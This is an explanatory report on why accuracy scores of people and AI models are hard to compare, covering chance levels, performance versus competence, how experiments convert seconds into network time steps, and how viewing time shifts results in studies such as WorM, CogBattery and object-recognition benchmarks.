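# Comparing the Accuracy of Humans and AI Models: How Time, Learning Rules and Training Data Distort the Score

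## What an accuracy score measures and why humans and models are compared

Psychologists measure mental abilities by giving people a task and counting the correct answers. AI researchers now give many of the same tasks to artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, and compare the percentages of correct answers. But people and programs approach the tasks so differently that a gap between their scores may have little to do with the ability being tested.

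WorM, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for working memory, illustrates the problem. Working memory is the ability to hold and manipulate information, such as a phone number, for a few seconds. *Decoding the Enigma* (Sikarwar and Zhang, 2023) assembled ten tasks from the psychology of working memory. In change detection, the subject sees a set of bars, then a blank gray image, then the bars again, and judges whether any bar has changed. In visual serial recall, the subject sees up to nine grid patterns one after another and must then pick them out in the same order. In spatial memory updating, the subject memorizes a marker's position in each of up to eight squares, mentally moves a marker in response to each of eight arrows, and then reports the markers' final positions.

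Sikarwar and Zhang trained several kinds of network on all ten tasks from scratch, so the networks began with random settings and no earlier training. They took the human results from nine experiments published between 1987 and 2015 and tested no people themselves.

Some of the networks turned out to behave a good deal like people, even though their training included no human data. One recalled the patterns at the start and end of a list better than those in the middle, which is also what people do. This is a match in the pattern across conditions: accuracy rises and falls in the same places. Absolute accuracy, the share of trials answered correctly taken as a level, is another matter, and here Sikarwar and Zhang advise caution. They give five reasons:

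- People experience time continuously, while the networks advance in discrete steps.
- Brains learn by mechanisms such as Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. The networks learn by back-propagation, which computes how much each connection contributed to an error and changes it accordingly.
- Biological neurons work differently from artificial ones, for instance in how they form and reshape their connections.
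- People have taken in something like a lifelong video stream, while the networks saw random still images. Sikarwar and Zhang call this a difference in "visual diets."
- Memory capacity differs between people and networks.

The rest of this report covers time, learning rules and training data. The other two reasons are harder to treat as distortions. Memory capacity is a good part of what a working-memory test is meant to measure, and much of what distinguishes biological neurons on this list concerns how brains learn. Sikarwar and Zhang offer the list only as a caution and do not estimate how many percentage points any of the five reasons accounts for.

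### What a network does with a task

A neural network is a very long calculation done by simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by an adjustable weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a new number. The network might take in the pixels of an image, for example, and produce a score for each possible answer.

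During training, a program presents a trial, compares the network's answer with the correct one, and uses back-propagation to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times with different trials. To test the network, researchers freeze the weights, present trials that were not in the training set and count the correct answers. People in a memory experiment, by contrast, can already see and follow instructions when they arrive, and they keep learning during the test. WorM's networks had to learn even how to extract shapes from an image, and instead of instructions they received a numerical code that identified the task.

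Nearly every model worth comparing with people is trained with back-propagation. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that the successes of deep learning come from many-layered networks trained this way, not from neural networks in general.

Memory tasks present items in sequence, and types of network differ in how they process a sequence. A recurrent network combines each item in turn with a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers that it carries forward. The network loses any information that the state doesn't preserve. Each update of the state is one time step, which has no fixed length in seconds. In WorM, the state had 96, 256 or 1,024 numbers, and two of the three recurrent designs had "gates" that control how much of the old state each update keeps.

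At each step, a transformer computes from all the items so far rather than from a single state that summarizes them. It gives some items more weight than others and labels each with its position. In principle, it can access an early item as easily as a late one, so human forgetting has no obvious counterpart in a transformer.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are mostly large transformers trained on text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats, with the number of tokens as its only measure of time.

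### Chance level and ceiling

An accuracy percentage means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. If the options are equally likely, the chance level is one divided by the number of options. In WorM, it is 50% on two-choice tasks and 11% on nine-choice tasks.

Suppose that a subject scores 75% on a task of each kind. Suppose also, as a simplification, that on every trial the subject either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If *k* is the share of answers known and *n* the number of options, then

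accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, which gives *k* = (accuracy − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*).

With two options, *k* is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5, or 50%. With nine options, it is (0.75 − 0.11)/0.89, or 72%. A score of 75% therefore means knowing half the answers with two options and nearly three quarters with nine. Luck is also a much better explanation of the two-choice result. Over 20 trials, a blind guesser gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time with two options, but only about once in 23 billion attempts with nine.

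The official chance level can be too low. In visual serial recall, the answer screen has nine places, but after a list of three patterns, six are blank. A subject who has learned only that blanks are never correct will guess right a third of the time, three times the official 11%.

How much guessing can matter is clear from Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, who tested people and 20 AI models on questions about images. Their source benchmarks offered between two and five options per question, so chance ranged from 50% down to 20%, and they cut every question to two options because the scores could not otherwise be pooled. For a subset of 192 questions they also ran the original format. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original ones, where chance was about 25%. This looks like a large drop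 in ability. Put through the formula above, however, the scores become 47% and 44%, so most of the drop is simply the loss of lucky guesses. (The correction is rough, since wrong answers are rarely all equally tempting.)

The ceiling, at the other end of the scale, is the highest score a test allows. A subject who reaches it may be capable of more than the test can measure. On WorM's change detection task the networks scored 100% no matter how many bars they had to retain, so we can't tell from the scores whether extra bars made the task harder for them. Sikarwar and Zhang suspect overfitting, meaning that the networks fitted their training trials too closely. That would be odd, because overfitting normally lowers accuracy on new trials, and the task may just have been too easy. When Sikarwar and Zhang replaced the blank gray image between the two displays with random visual noise, a network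 that had solved the original task could not learn the new one at all. Neither version therefore gives a curve that can be usefully compared with the human one.

### Performance and competence

Even a score far from both limits shows only what a system did on a particular test. Cognitive scientists call this performance and distinguish it from competence, which is what the system is able to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in the 1960s, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that every comparison of people with machines should take it into account.

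Firestone's human example is the infant who drops a favorite toy with no apparent concern for where it will go. This could reflect poor motor control as easily as ignorance that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They knew that unsupported objects fall, but the earlier test had depended on more than that knowledge.

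*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without the word "knows," which may seem strange when applied to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

A machine can fail a task despite having at least part of the ability it requires, as OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did on some visual puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3 on 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few colored grids before and after some transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. o3 had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. When it received the puzzles as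 images and could run its own computer code, it produced the correct grid on 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule on 40.0%. So on at least a tenth of the puzzles, it found the rule but still got the grid wrong. People, who also saw images, produced correct grids on 73%.

In the same experiment, accuracy understated o3's ability to abstract when the grids were images but overstated it when they were tables of numbers. With the tables, o3's accuracy rose to 75.6%, slightly above the human figure. But about 27% of those correct grids rested on a rule that was wrong or that exploited some accident of the examples, such as the arbitrary numbers that stood for colors. For people the share was about 7%, although Beger and colleagues could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules.

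Much of the models' trouble with the images was probably in seeing them correctly. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) read models' written reasoning on three similar sets of puzzles and traced about 80% of the failures to misperceived images.

Obstacles of this kind lower some test-takers' scores more than others'. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested language models' grammar in two ways: by asking which of two sentences was more grammatical, and by checking which one the model assigned the higher probability. Models scored lower on the direct question, which requires them to handle a question about language as well as the grammar itself. The gap was widest for models with fewer parameters (weights) and less training, much as awkward test formats hurt younger children most.

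If any failure can be blamed on the test, no failure will ever count as evidence against a model. Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, because sometimes the failure persists. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and this makes a real difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans much more likely.

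What counts as an obstacle also depends on the test's purpose. Firestone treats limited working memory as a mere constraint that keeps people from following long sentences they could in principle understand, but WorM tests working memory itself.

Human scores also measure performance under particular conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on puzzles like those o3 attempted, describes its average as "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at the going pay rate. Higher pay for correct answers, or more time pressure, might have changed that average.

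### Three questions behind the comparison

Whether any of this spoils a comparison depends on its purpose. A comparison can have at least three purposes, and each requires different evidence.

One question is who does the job better now. An employer or a hospital may need to know this, and absolute accuracy is the right kind of measure for them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks progress in a similar way, expressing the score of each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline, the human score used for comparison. But on a two-choice test where people score 80%, random guessing would reach 62.5% of the human baseline, and on a test where people score 95%, no model could exceed about 105%. The test may also not resemble the job. Melanie Mitchell's essay *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* argues that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability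 is not the same as beating them at that ability.

Researchers may instead want to know whether the model works like a human mind. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, note that cognitive scientists want to know whether a network can account for human behavior in detail as the task changes, and have little interest in its score for its own sake. A network that beats people is still useful to them. Psychologists have long taken "ideal observer" models, which do as well as the available information allows, and added noise or memory limits until the models err as people do. But a high score is not evidence that a model works like a human mind. In WorM's marker-updating task, people and recurrent networks became less accurate as the number of squares grew. One transformer scored well by behaving differently from people. Its accuracy at first rose, and with eight squares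 it beat recurrent networks that had much larger states. *CogGym* (2026) adds that benchmark accuracy rarely captures people's systematic biases or the differences between individuals.

The last question is who learns better from the same experience. This is the hardest to answer with a lab task, because much has already shaped human participants before they arrive. Ma and Peters list brain architecture, the surrounding world, development and evolution. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) puts a five-year-old's evolutionary head start in vision at 500 million years. People also cannot set their knowledge aside during an experiment. Cowley and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, give the example of a driver scanning the road for pedestrians, who cannot switch off everything else they know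 about how pedestrians behave.

Differences in time most weaken claims that a model works like a human mind. People's memories fade over seconds, but a network's only measure of time is the number of steps a researcher gives it. Time can also change the result of a comparison of who does a job better, if people were tested under a limit that the job does not impose. In the study by Kang and colleagues, 13 of the 20 models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 outscored people who read the question first and took as long as they wanted. In comparisons of who learns better, time matters mainly because a longer look gives the learner more to learn from.

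The learning rule hardly matters when the question is whether a human or a model does a job better. A hospital that needs accurate X-ray readings has no reason to care how the reader learned to make them. The rule does matter for claims about the human mind, especially claims about how people acquire an ability. A network trained by back-propagation might still end up behaving like an adult, so the difference between its learning rule and the brain's is a reason to doubt such claims but doesn't refute them. When the question is who learns better, the learning rule is part of the comparison. It distorts the conclusion only when someone credits the result to another feature, such as the design of the network's memory.

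Differences in training and experience mostly don't matter when the question is who does the job better, since people bring their schooling to work as well. The exception is a model whose training data included the test questions and their answers, because its score may not carry over to new cases. These differences are a more general problem for claims about the human mind. A network that has seen only still images may differ from people for that reason and not because its memory works differently. Comparing who learns better requires equal experience. WorM's networks and the people in the nine older experiments had nothing close to it, so their scores cannot show which learns better.

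## How experiments convert seconds into model steps

A researcher who gives a neural network a memory test designed for people must first decide how long one time step lasts. A three-second wait can become one, thirty or three thousand steps.

Stolzenburg and Ruh note in *Neural Networks and Continuous Time* (2016) that mental processes run continuously, and that it is unclear how finely a modeler should divide time into steps or how far back the model's inputs should reach. Machine-learning researchers can usually ignore this problem. Their recurrent networks nearly always run in discrete time, according to *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), so stimuli that are several seconds apart in real life can reach the network at consecutive steps.

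### Cutting one second into steps

Neuroscientists who want more realistic timing often use leaky units, whose activity drains away unless some input renews it. In its simplest form, a leaky unit follows the equation

*τ* d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + input

where *r* is the unit's activity, d*r*/d*t* is how fast the activity is changing, and *τ* (tau) is a time constant that sets how slowly it leaks. In a full network, the input includes signals from other units. Without any input, the activity falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and the share left after a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*).

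A computer approximates this smooth curve in steps of length Δ*t*. The usual recipe, Euler's method, treats the rate of change as constant within each step:

*r*(*t*+1) = (1 − Δ*t*/*τ*) *r*(*t*) + (Δ*t*/*τ*) input

Here *r*(*t*+1) is the activity one step later. Suppose that a unit holds a memory trace with an activity of 1, that its time constant is 1,000 milliseconds, and that it receives no input during a one-second delay. The exact remainder is e^(−1), or 0.368. The stepwise version leaves a different amount for each step length:

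| Step length | Steps in one second | Share kept per step | Left after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 100 | 0.99 | 0.366 |
| 100 ms | 10 | 0.9 | 0.349 |
| 500 ms | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 ms | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So the same unit keeps more than a third of the memory or none of it, depending on the step length, a setting that isn't meant to affect memory. The stepwise version always loses too much here, because the unit leaks at its starting rate for the whole step, while a real leak would slow down as the activity fell. Steps longer than the time constant give meaningless results. A step of 1,550 milliseconds, for example, would multiply the activity by −0.55 and make it negative, which is why the recipe requires steps shorter than *τ*.

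Replacing 1 − Δ*t*/*τ* with e^(−Δ*t*/*τ*) fixes this error, giving exactly 0.368 for every step length in the table. But no formula can recover what happens within a step. *Bullet Trains* (2026) tested the effect of losing this timing on a spiking network, in which units communicate through brief pulses. The task was inspired by the way barn owls locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. The researchers rounded every pulse to the nearest multiple of the step length, in both training and testing. Accuracy was highest without rounding, fell as the steps grew, and was close to the chance level of 33% with steps of 2 milliseconds or more. No people took this test, and few memory tests depend on such small time differences.

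A trained network can remember for longer than its leak alone would allow if it learns connections through which its units keep re-exciting one another. *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024) describes a recurrent network that keeps 80% of its state at each step and has to bridge a delay of 45 steps. The leak alone would leave 0.8 to the power of 45, or about 0.004%, of the original trace, but the network can still do the task if it learns such connections. WorM's plain recurrent networks rely entirely on these connections to retain information because they have no leak term. They correspond to the last row of the table, where each update completely replaces the old activity.

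The number of steps also affects training. When back-propagation trains a recurrent network, the error signal passes backward through every step, and each step multiplies it by the connection weights. Over a long delay, the signal can explode or vanish. If each step shrank it by 10%, about 35% would be left after 10 steps but only 0.003% after 100. Finer steps imitate continuous time better, but they make the same one-second delay harder to learn. Gates and careful starting weights ease the problem considerably. Still, if a network scores lower with finer steps, the cause may be a training problem rather than a worse memory.

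### One stimulus per step

In WorM, Sikarwar and Zhang present one stimulus per time step instead of using a time constant, so the network receives each display that people saw as a single update. Their appendix shows that the amount of human time a step stands for varies by task. While the subject views the items to remember, one step stands for 100 milliseconds in change detection, 750 in spatial free recall (remembering which squares of a grid turned red) and 1,550 in visual serial recall.

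The length of a step also changes within a single trial. In change detection, a step lasts 100 milliseconds for the original bars, 150 for each blank image and 2,000 for the test display. The marker-updating task has no conversion, because people had unlimited time or the timing varied. Sikarwar and Zhang acknowledge that other conversions are possible and list better alignment in time as a goal for future work.

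The rule does little harm when a finding concerns only the order of items. For example, people and networks both recall the first and last items of a list best, and the order is the same whether each item lasts a tenth of a second or a minute. The rule is a bigger problem for claims about retention intervals (the delays between seeing something and being tested on it), because those claims are about time.

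Sikarwar and Zhang tested how delay affects visual item recognition. The subject sees four to ten grid patterns, then a series of blank gray images, and then decides which of two patterns was in the list. The delay was 0, 2, 4, 5 or 6 steps, with each step standing for one second. A gated recurrent network with 1,024 numbers in its state showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the delays. They conclude that short delays have minimal effects on working memory, in line with the human results.

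When the network is said to remember something for six seconds, it has processed six gray images, each counted as one second. The same network also learned change detection, where a gray image stands for 150 milliseconds, so six of them would make 0.9 seconds. That is roughly the delay in the standard human version, according to the HED Task Catalog's *Change Detection Task*. If the appendix had set each step at ten seconds, the network would have "remembered" for a minute with the same weights. The result is evidence about how many blank inputs the network can retain information across, and the seconds come only from the conversion. The training set also included trials with every one of these delays, so back-propagation had already adjusted the weights to cope with them.

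The human data come from *The effect of retention interval on serial position curves for item recognition* (Kerr, Avons and Ward, 1999), which reports nine experiments with lists of four unfamiliar items. Delaying the test made people worse at recognizing the final item. A loss on one item in four may look small when averaged over the whole list, so Sikarwar and Zhang's phrase "minimal effects" is not exactly wrong. However, they also describe the advantage of the last items as slightly stronger after the delay, and the poorer recognition of the final item suggests the opposite.

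### What happens during a delay

Psychologists disagree about whether time itself causes forgetting. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* contrasts two accounts. On the decay account, a memory fades over time unless the person rehearses or refreshes it. On the interference account, other mental activities damage the memory, and time matters only because those activities take time. When an experiment converts seconds into model steps, the model's delay must therefore correspond to the right number of seconds if memories decay, or contain the right events if interference causes forgetting.

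There is evidence that people forget both when they are distracted during a delay and when they have nothing to do. According to the review *A cognitive nose*, people remember words and images less well after longer delays if they have to do something distracting, such as counting backward. Smells are an exception: in most studies, people who counted backward for up to about 30 seconds remembered them just as well. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* cites studies in which people forgot visual or spatial material during delays with nothing to do. In one of them, people forgot unconventional characters but not English letters, perhaps because an unfamiliar shape is hard to refresh in the mind. The half-filled grids in WorM are probably closer to the unconventional characters.

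A delay made of gray images causes neither kind of forgetting in a network. The stored information doesn't fade by itself, and because the input is identical every time, training can find weights that let a gray image pass with little effect on that information. In Sikarwar and Zhang's noise version of change detection, every pixel shown during the delay took a random value, so training could no longer rely on identical input. Only their smallest gated network, with 96 numbers in its state, failed to learn this version, though it had scored 100% on the original task.

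Noise adds no time to the delay, so the perfect score must have depended on the delay being empty. Sikarwar and Zhang report the noise test only for that small network, so it is uncertain how widely this result applies. A larger network might have learned to ignore the noise. Failing to learn a task is also different from learning it and then forgetting the bars on each trial. There is no human score for this version, but human accuracy might well have dropped too, because psychologists use images like these, called masks, to disrupt the processing of whatever came just before.

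### When the past stays in view

Transformers are even less prone to forgetting, since they can access earlier items directly. Any word within the context window (the text the model can take in at once) remains fully available, although the model may still fail to use it.

Waiting makes no difference either. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model performs no computation between messages in a conversation. When a message arrives, the model receives its tokens but cannot tell how long the user spent on them. Someone may take ten minutes to type a short question or a second to paste in a long document.

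Language models can reason about elapsed time from clues in the text. Wang and colleagues asked six models which of two chatbot replies had taken longer to generate. From the replies alone, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time, mostly by judging length. The researchers then added token counts and timestamps that contradicted the lengths. The four ordinary models now scored between 13% and 49%, while the two trained to reason at length before answering scored above 94%. But a timestamp is only more text to a model, so telling it that 20 minutes have passed does not change a word list earlier in the prompt.

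This is a serious problem for anyone giving language models the standard memory tests. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the results with published human data. The paper reports that digit span, in which people repeat a series of digits, lost its timing and no longer adapted the list length to the test-taker. Operation span, in which people judge equations while remembering letters, lost its deadline for the equations. A word-learning test lost its real delays and kept only labels for its stages. In all of these tests, the material to be remembered stayed in the models' context.

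In the digit-span test, the models correctly recalled nine-digit lists in the original order 75.0% of the time, and people 32.7%. When the lists had only three digits but had to be recalled in reverse, the models were right 61.1% of the time and people 96.1%. Overall, the models' accuracy was 42 percentage points higher forward than backward, while people's was only 5 points higher. Someone who saw only the forward scores might conclude that the models have a far better short-term memory than people, although the backward scores point to the opposite conclusion.

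Hou and colleagues say that neither set of scores estimates capacity, because the digits remained visible. For the models, repeating digits forward is copying, and a person with the list on a sheet of paper would presumably get nearly all of them right too. The backward task is harder for the models even though the digits are just as available, so a shortage of storage doesn't explain their errors. The human test also adapted to each person, so the people who got as far as nine digits were probably better than average.

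Another of the tests, n-back, supports this reading. The subject sees one letter at a time and has to say whether it matches the letter two places earlier. People find this hard because they have to remember the recent letters and keep updating them. The models could see every earlier letter and their own earlier answers, yet they reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. Their rate was still higher when Hou and colleagues excluded sixteen models that gave nearly the same answer every time. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain the models' errors. Some may have misapplied the rule or miscounted the positions.

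In the word-learning test, the models recalled 13.5 of 16 words in the first round and people recalled 7.2. Over five rounds, people gained about one and a half words per round, while the models' scores fell slightly. Because the list was visible throughout, Hou and colleagues don't interpret the models' high first score as excellent memory or their lack of improvement as an inability to learn, as a psychologist normally would. They point out that no people took the text versions, so any gap reflects both the change of format and the difference between people and models. Their panel of 54 models is also limited, with no closed models and only three that reasoned at length before answering.

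### When people answer late

Researchers can sometimes avoid most of these problems by feeding the model the same continuous recording that people watch. Basgol, Ayhan and Ugur (2022) did this in *Predictive Event Segmentation and Representation with Neural Networks*, a study of how people divide experience into events. They made a video of about four and a half minutes in which moving dots represented the joints of a person performing actions such as walking, jumping and sitting down. Participants pressed a key whenever they thought one event had ended and another had begun. They watched the video twice to mark the shortest meaningful events and twice to mark the longest, and the analysis used the second viewing of each kind.

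The model predicted each body posture from the previous one and marked a boundary when its prediction error rose unusually high. It received four frames per second, so every step represented 250 milliseconds. This conversion avoids the inconsistencies of using one stimulus per step.

But the human and model responses still differed in timing, because a person has to notice the change, decide that it counts as a boundary and press the key, while the model could respond on the step when the change occurred. In a moment-by-moment comparison, a model that agreed perfectly with the participants would seem to disagree with them. Basgol and colleagues therefore shifted the model's responses by up to eight frames, or two seconds, and calculated their correlation with the human responses at each shift. The correlation peaked at 0.254 for short events, with a shift of half a second, and at 0.196 for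 long events, with a shift of one second. Individual participants averaged 0.394 for short events and 0.366 for long ones.

Some correction of this kind is necessary, but choosing the best of several shifts after seeing the results inflates the model's score a little. Basgol and colleagues partly guarded against this by applying the same shifts to two simpler control models, one of which placed boundaries at random, and both did worse. The exact lags are less certain. Only 14 participants remained in the analysis, and the researchers grouped the human key presses into one-second intervals, so a lag of half a second is hard to tell from a lag of one second. It would be safer to measure the lag separately, for instance by having the same people press a key at obvious changes, and to fix the shift in advance.

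### What a better conversion requires

First, a step must represent the same amount of time in every phase of a task, so that a display lasting twice as long takes twice as many steps. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) describes a network with such steps. It receives two line orientations one after the other, with delays of varying length, and later has to report both. Each trial lasts 500 steps, and each step is a tenth of the units' time constant. The approximation error is therefore the same as in the 100-millisecond row of the table above, where 0.349 of the trace remains instead of 0.368. Once a researcher gives the time constant a value in milliseconds, they can calculate the length of every delay.

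A researcher should also repeat the experiment with several step lengths, retraining the network each time. If accuracy after a two-second delay is about the same with steps of 100, 50 and 25 milliseconds, the result probably does not depend on the conversion. If accuracy changes a lot, the score partly depends on the step length or on how hard the network was to train.

The model also needs some way to forget. One option is to add random noise to each unit at every step, as the network with the line orientations does, so that errors build up over the delay. The noise then has to shrink as the steps get shorter. In a unit that simply holds its value, random errors grow with the square root of the number of steps, so dividing a second into ten times as many steps without reducing the noise would make the memory drift about three times as far.

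Transformers need a different mechanism. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, reduced the influence of each earlier word according to its distance from the current one. They trained small language models on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. Compared with models with perfect memory, these models learned language slightly worse when the fading began immediately, but better when it spared the most recent three to seven words. The better learners were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so a more human kind of memory did not make the models behave more like people. The fading also depends on the number of words rather than seconds, so it would be the same for a fast reader and a slow one.

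Finally, what the model receives during a delay should resemble what people were doing. If the participants counted backward, the model should receive an input that makes comparable demands on it. If they looked at a blank screen, a row of identical gray images is defensible, but the noise result in WorM is a good reason to test a filled delay as well and report both scores. For a language model, a word list remains perfectly intact as long as it is in the context. If the researcher deletes it, only what the model has written about it remains. Putting a lot of other text between the list and the question may make the right words harder to pick out. This could test interference, but it involves no decay over time.

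## How viewing time and thinking time change the score

People and networks can tie on a test or finish more than 20 points apart, depending on how long the people can look at each image. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, showed people photographs of nine kinds of everyday object, including mugs, vases and plungers, and asked them to type a one-word name for each. The images came from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in odd places and at odd angles. Half showed the full scene, and half had most of the background cut away. One group of 25 people looked at each image for as long as they liked. Another 25 saw it for 50 milliseconds, a twentieth of a second, followed by a mask of visual noise.

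Kul and Wills gave the same images to several networks, which had to pick one of 1,000 labels. The best was CoCa, a model trained on images paired with text.

| Images | People, own pace | People, 50 ms | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated objects | 96% | 83% | 75% |
| Full images | 94% | 71% | 70% |

When people worked at their own pace, they beat CoCa by 21 points on isolated objects and 24 points on full images. When they saw each image for only 50 milliseconds, their lead shrank to 8 points and 1 point. The 1-point gap amounts to a tie, since the data fitted "no difference" about four times as well as "a difference." Kul and Wills would therefore have reported a clear human win on full images if they had run only the self-paced version, and a tie if they had run only the 50-millisecond version.

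The own-pace scores may overstate people's accuracy somewhat, because Kul and Wills used only images to which eight volunteers had all given the same name. The answer options also matter. In a later experiment, 398 people saw full images of the same nine kinds of object for 50 milliseconds, but picked from nine options instead of typing a name. They scored 86%, and CoCa, now limited to the same categories, scored 92%. CoCa was clearly ahead, although it had tied with people earlier at the same viewing time.

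### Why researchers hurry people

Most image-recognition networks are feedforward, so signals pass once from the first layer to the last and every image gets the same amount of calculation. Human vision starts similarly. Signals from the eye reach the top of the brain's visual hierarchy in about 70 to 100 milliseconds, according to Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*. But later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and this exchange can continue while the person looks. Researchers try to cut it short by showing an image briefly and then masking it, so that the person gets a single pass like the network.

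Kul and Wills used 200 milliseconds in one of their experiments because human processing is probably still mostly feedforward at that point. *SNAP* (2025), a benchmark of how shooting conditions affect the recognition of photographs, set the same limit for its human baseline. Its 43 participants sat in a blacked-out room, and each image was followed by noise.

A viewing time of 200 milliseconds is probably too long to prevent feedback within the visual system. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that this feedback starts after about 80 milliseconds. Even 13 milliseconds may allow some feedback. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* (Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which people spot a target in a stream of images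 shown for 13 milliseconds each. Some researchers think that people can do this with a single pass through the visual system, without feedback. However, when others added masks that disrupt feedback more effectively, people did no better than chance, which suggests that they had been relying on feedback.

A strict time limit suits a study of how closely networks resemble the early stages of human vision, but not a test of whether humans or networks recognize objects better. Kul and Wills say that their 200-millisecond score is not an upper bound on human performance.

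How much a time limit lowers people's accuracy depends on the images. In an online test in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people were 92% as accurate after seeing an image for 100 milliseconds as after seeing it for two seconds. The difference was much larger in *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020), where people had to judge, for example, whether someone in a photograph was drinking. They were right about 72% of the time after 50 milliseconds and over 90% after 800. With two options, the guessing formula turns these scores into 44% and at least 80% of answers known, so the longer viewing time nearly doubled the share of answers people knew.

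Test sets may contain too few images that people recognize better with a longer look. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured how hard an image is by how long people need to view it to recognize it. They showed images for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and collected over 200,000 responses. According to MIT's *Image recognition accuracy*, existing test sets, including ObjectNet, leaned toward images that people recognize quickly. Larger models had improved considerably on those images but less on the hard ones. A model's average score can therefore rise a lot while the model remains weak on the images where extra time helps people most.

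People can outperform AI models even when they see an image only briefly. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) reports that people who saw distorted images for 100 milliseconds classified them better than the best networks of the time.

### Giving a network something like time

People usually get more answers right when they take longer, and they can sacrifice some accuracy to respond sooner. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. An ordinary feedforward network doesn't have one, because it makes one pass and gives one answer. Researchers have therefore built networks that can answer after different amounts of calculation, in four main ways:

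- Recurrent cycles: each layer receives its own previous output along with the new input, and the network can run for one cycle or several.
- Early exits: small classifiers sit at several depths of a feedforward network, and each can give an answer before the deeper layers have run.
- Cascaded layers: signals need one time step to cross each block of layers, so an early answer rests on unfinished calculations in the deeper blocks.
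- Accumulated noisy passes: the network processes the same image repeatedly with slightly different weights and adds up the results until one answer has enough support.

*Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025) compared 148 people with networks that use cycles, exits and cascades. The people sorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, by clicking a button. A beep sounded 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds after the image appeared, and they had to respond as close to the beep as possible. The delay stayed the same throughout a block of trials. Some images were in color and others in gray, with varying amounts of noise or blur.

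The beep sets the same response time for easy and hard images. It would have been easier to let people answer when they were ready and then sort the answers by speed, but the slow answers would have included more of the hard images, because people take longer over them. Extra time could then have looked useless or even harmful.

Accuracy rose smoothly with time, from near the chance level of 6.25% to about 75%. People were close to guessing at 500 milliseconds, while those in the study by Kul and Wills named 71% of objects after a 50-millisecond view, because the two time limits covered different things. Kul and Wills limited only the viewing time and let people answer at leisure. Subramanian and colleagues kept the image on the screen, but people had to see it, decide, find the right button and click it before time ran out. Many couldn't do all this in 500 milliseconds, and the researchers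 counted a missing answer as a random guess.

The researchers paired each network's five answers with the five beeps in order, a choice similar to converting a delay into steps. The pairing is slightly uneven, since the first gap between beeps lasts 400 milliseconds and the others 200, while the network always advances by one step. The researchers checked that later steps involve more computation, and in every network the step number correlated strongly with the number of arithmetic operations (0.70 to 0.96).

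They then compared people and networks on three measures. The curve-fit error is the typical distance between a network's accuracy and a person's across the five times. For each level of noise or blur, it is

error = √(average over the five times of (network accuracy − human accuracy)²)

and the researchers averaged the results over all levels. Suppose that a person scores 10%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 70% at the five beeps. A network that scores 44% at every step has the same average accuracy, yet its error is 21.5 points. A network that always scores 10 points more than the person has an error of only 10. So the measure favors a curve with the right shape, but it also penalizes a network for being better than people.

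The other measures were category-wise correlation and steepness. Category-wise correlation is high if the same categories are easy and hard for a network as for people at the same times. Steepness is how abruptly accuracy changes with time.

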